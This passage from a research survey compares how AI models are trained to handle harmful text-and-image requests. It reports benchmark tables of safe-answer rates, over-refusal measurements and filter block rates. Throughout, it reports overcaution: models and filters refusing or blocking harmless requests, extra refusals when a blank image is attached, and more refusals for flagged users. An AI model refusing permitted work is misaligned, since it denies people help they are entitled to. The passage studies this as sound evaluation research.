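Safe RLHF-V subtracts a penalty for harm from the reward, so enough helpfulness can outweigh some harm. Multiplication prevents this for severe violations, because their reward is zero however helpful the response is. With multiplication, a bare refusal earns little even when the request is risky, whereas Think-Reflect-Revise gives it the full score on safety requests.

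Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT to compare two models that differed only in their safety training, and to compare o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. In the first comparison, safe-completion training made answers to ambiguous requests safer. Safety was otherwise about the same, apart from a small decline on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones.

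Helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by more than one point on a 1-to-4 scale in the controlled pair. The score covers only safe answers, so this rise doesn't mean that the model helped more with harm. A bare refusal gets 1, safety advice 2 and a concrete alternative 3. On harmless requests, where over-refusal would show up, helpfulness rose only slightly in the controlled pair.

People also compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without knowing which model had written them:

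| Model | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful than the other in its pair |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The controlled pair is the best evidence here that a model can become more helpful without becoming less safe, because nothing else about the training changed. GPT-5 Thinking's remaining mistakes were also less severe than o3's. On prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe answers could have caused moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

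Yuan and colleagues give no separate results for prompts with images. DUAL-Bench suggests that GPT-5 stopped refusing to describe pictures with harmful text, but it can't show that safe-completion training was the reason, since GPT-5 differs from GPT-4.1 in other ways. GPT-5 also rarely gave the kind of safe completion that Ren and colleagues wanted. The test in OpenAI's policy on wrongdoing is whether an answer would make harm materially easier, and reading out a question usually wouldn't.

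### Current models without filters

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) includes a test that uses harmful requests combining text and images. Astra generally gave safer answers than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It did worse on hateful content, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Older models were already close to the maximum on what appears to be the same test. Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, a third-party copy of the results from December 2025, lists these shares of safe answers:

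| Category | GPT-4o | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 98.9% | 93.5% | 96.8% |
| Extremism | 96.4% | 96.2% | 98.0% |
| Illicit content | 94.6% | 97.2% | 98.8% |
| Attack planning | 95.6% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 98.0% | 98.2% | 99.6% |
| Erotic content | 99.5% | 98.7% | 99.4% |

A model that refused everything would presumably score 100% in every row, so interpreting these results requires a matching test with harmless images. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and adds fewer unnecessary or judgmental caveats, but it doesn't give separate results for requests with images. The difficult prompts in OpenAI's main safety benchmark came from cases that existing models handled badly, which may also exaggerate a new model's advantage over them.

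OpenAI ran these safety benchmarks without system-level safeguards, so they measure the model's own behaviour. But OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more when the system has flagged a user as potentially high-risk, so in use the model could refuse a harmless question from a flagged user that it would answer for another user.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model's over-refusal rate is among the lowest of any recent model. The card's summary gives no results for harmless requests with images. The card also reports that safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt made the model handle harmful requests better than it did through the API without a system prompt. Anthropic found the same with Mythos 5.1. The Gemini experiment in MOSSBench is a reason to check whether such instructions also increase needless refusals.

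*MUSE* (2026), a study by outside researchers, sent 200 harmful requests to several models as text and as images. Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused 92% as text and 96% as images, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 93% and 96%. GPT-4o refused 96% as text but 71% as images, though none of its valid answers to the images fully complied. *MUSE* gives no matching rates for harmless requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the models that refused many more harmless requests when Zhang and colleagues attached a blank image.

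### Filters around the model

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) describes two products that use the same model. Fable, which anyone can use, has stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. If the two products refuse different requests on these subjects, the difference should therefore come from the safeguards rather than the weights.

According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2's filters blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1's. Blocks fell by about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. Anthropic considers the safeguards equally robust. When a filter blocks a request, an older Claude model answers instead, so the user may still get help.

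The 55% counts both justified and needless blocks, so it does not measure the reduction in over-refusal, and there is no separate figure for images. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic reports that it revised the written rules for its biology filter to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained the filter on new examples based on those rules. The filter now blocks far fewer harmless biology questions than it did when Fable 5 launched.

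Images make filtering harder. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) tested filters on 428 harmless image-text pairs in which the image or the text might look unsafe by itself. Even the best filter wrongly flagged 42.5% of them. The pairs were deliberately difficult, and the test did not include Anthropic's filters. Still, training a VLM to answer such requests does little good if a filter blocks them.

### What developers disclose about written feedback

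OpenAI's safe-completion method uses written policies to produce its training examples, but the feedback on a model's own answers is two scores. Yuan and colleagues don't describe any written comments like those in DRESS. According to the training section of the Astra card, reinforcement learning teaches the model to reason, recognise its mistakes and follow safety guidelines. That section doesn't mention written feedback.

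Anthropic disclosed training with written criticism in *Constitutional AI*, but that paper is from 2022 and covers text-only models, so it doesn't show how Anthropic now trains Claude to handle images. Fable's biology filter is also trained with written rules, but those rules aren't used to train the model that answers.

A company may use written feedback even if these documents don't mention it. A reward model could write a critique before scoring, as in MM-RLHF, and a short summary of the training might mention only reinforcement learning. Without knowing which companies used written feedback, nobody outside them can treat the safety of current commercial models as evidence for or against training on it.
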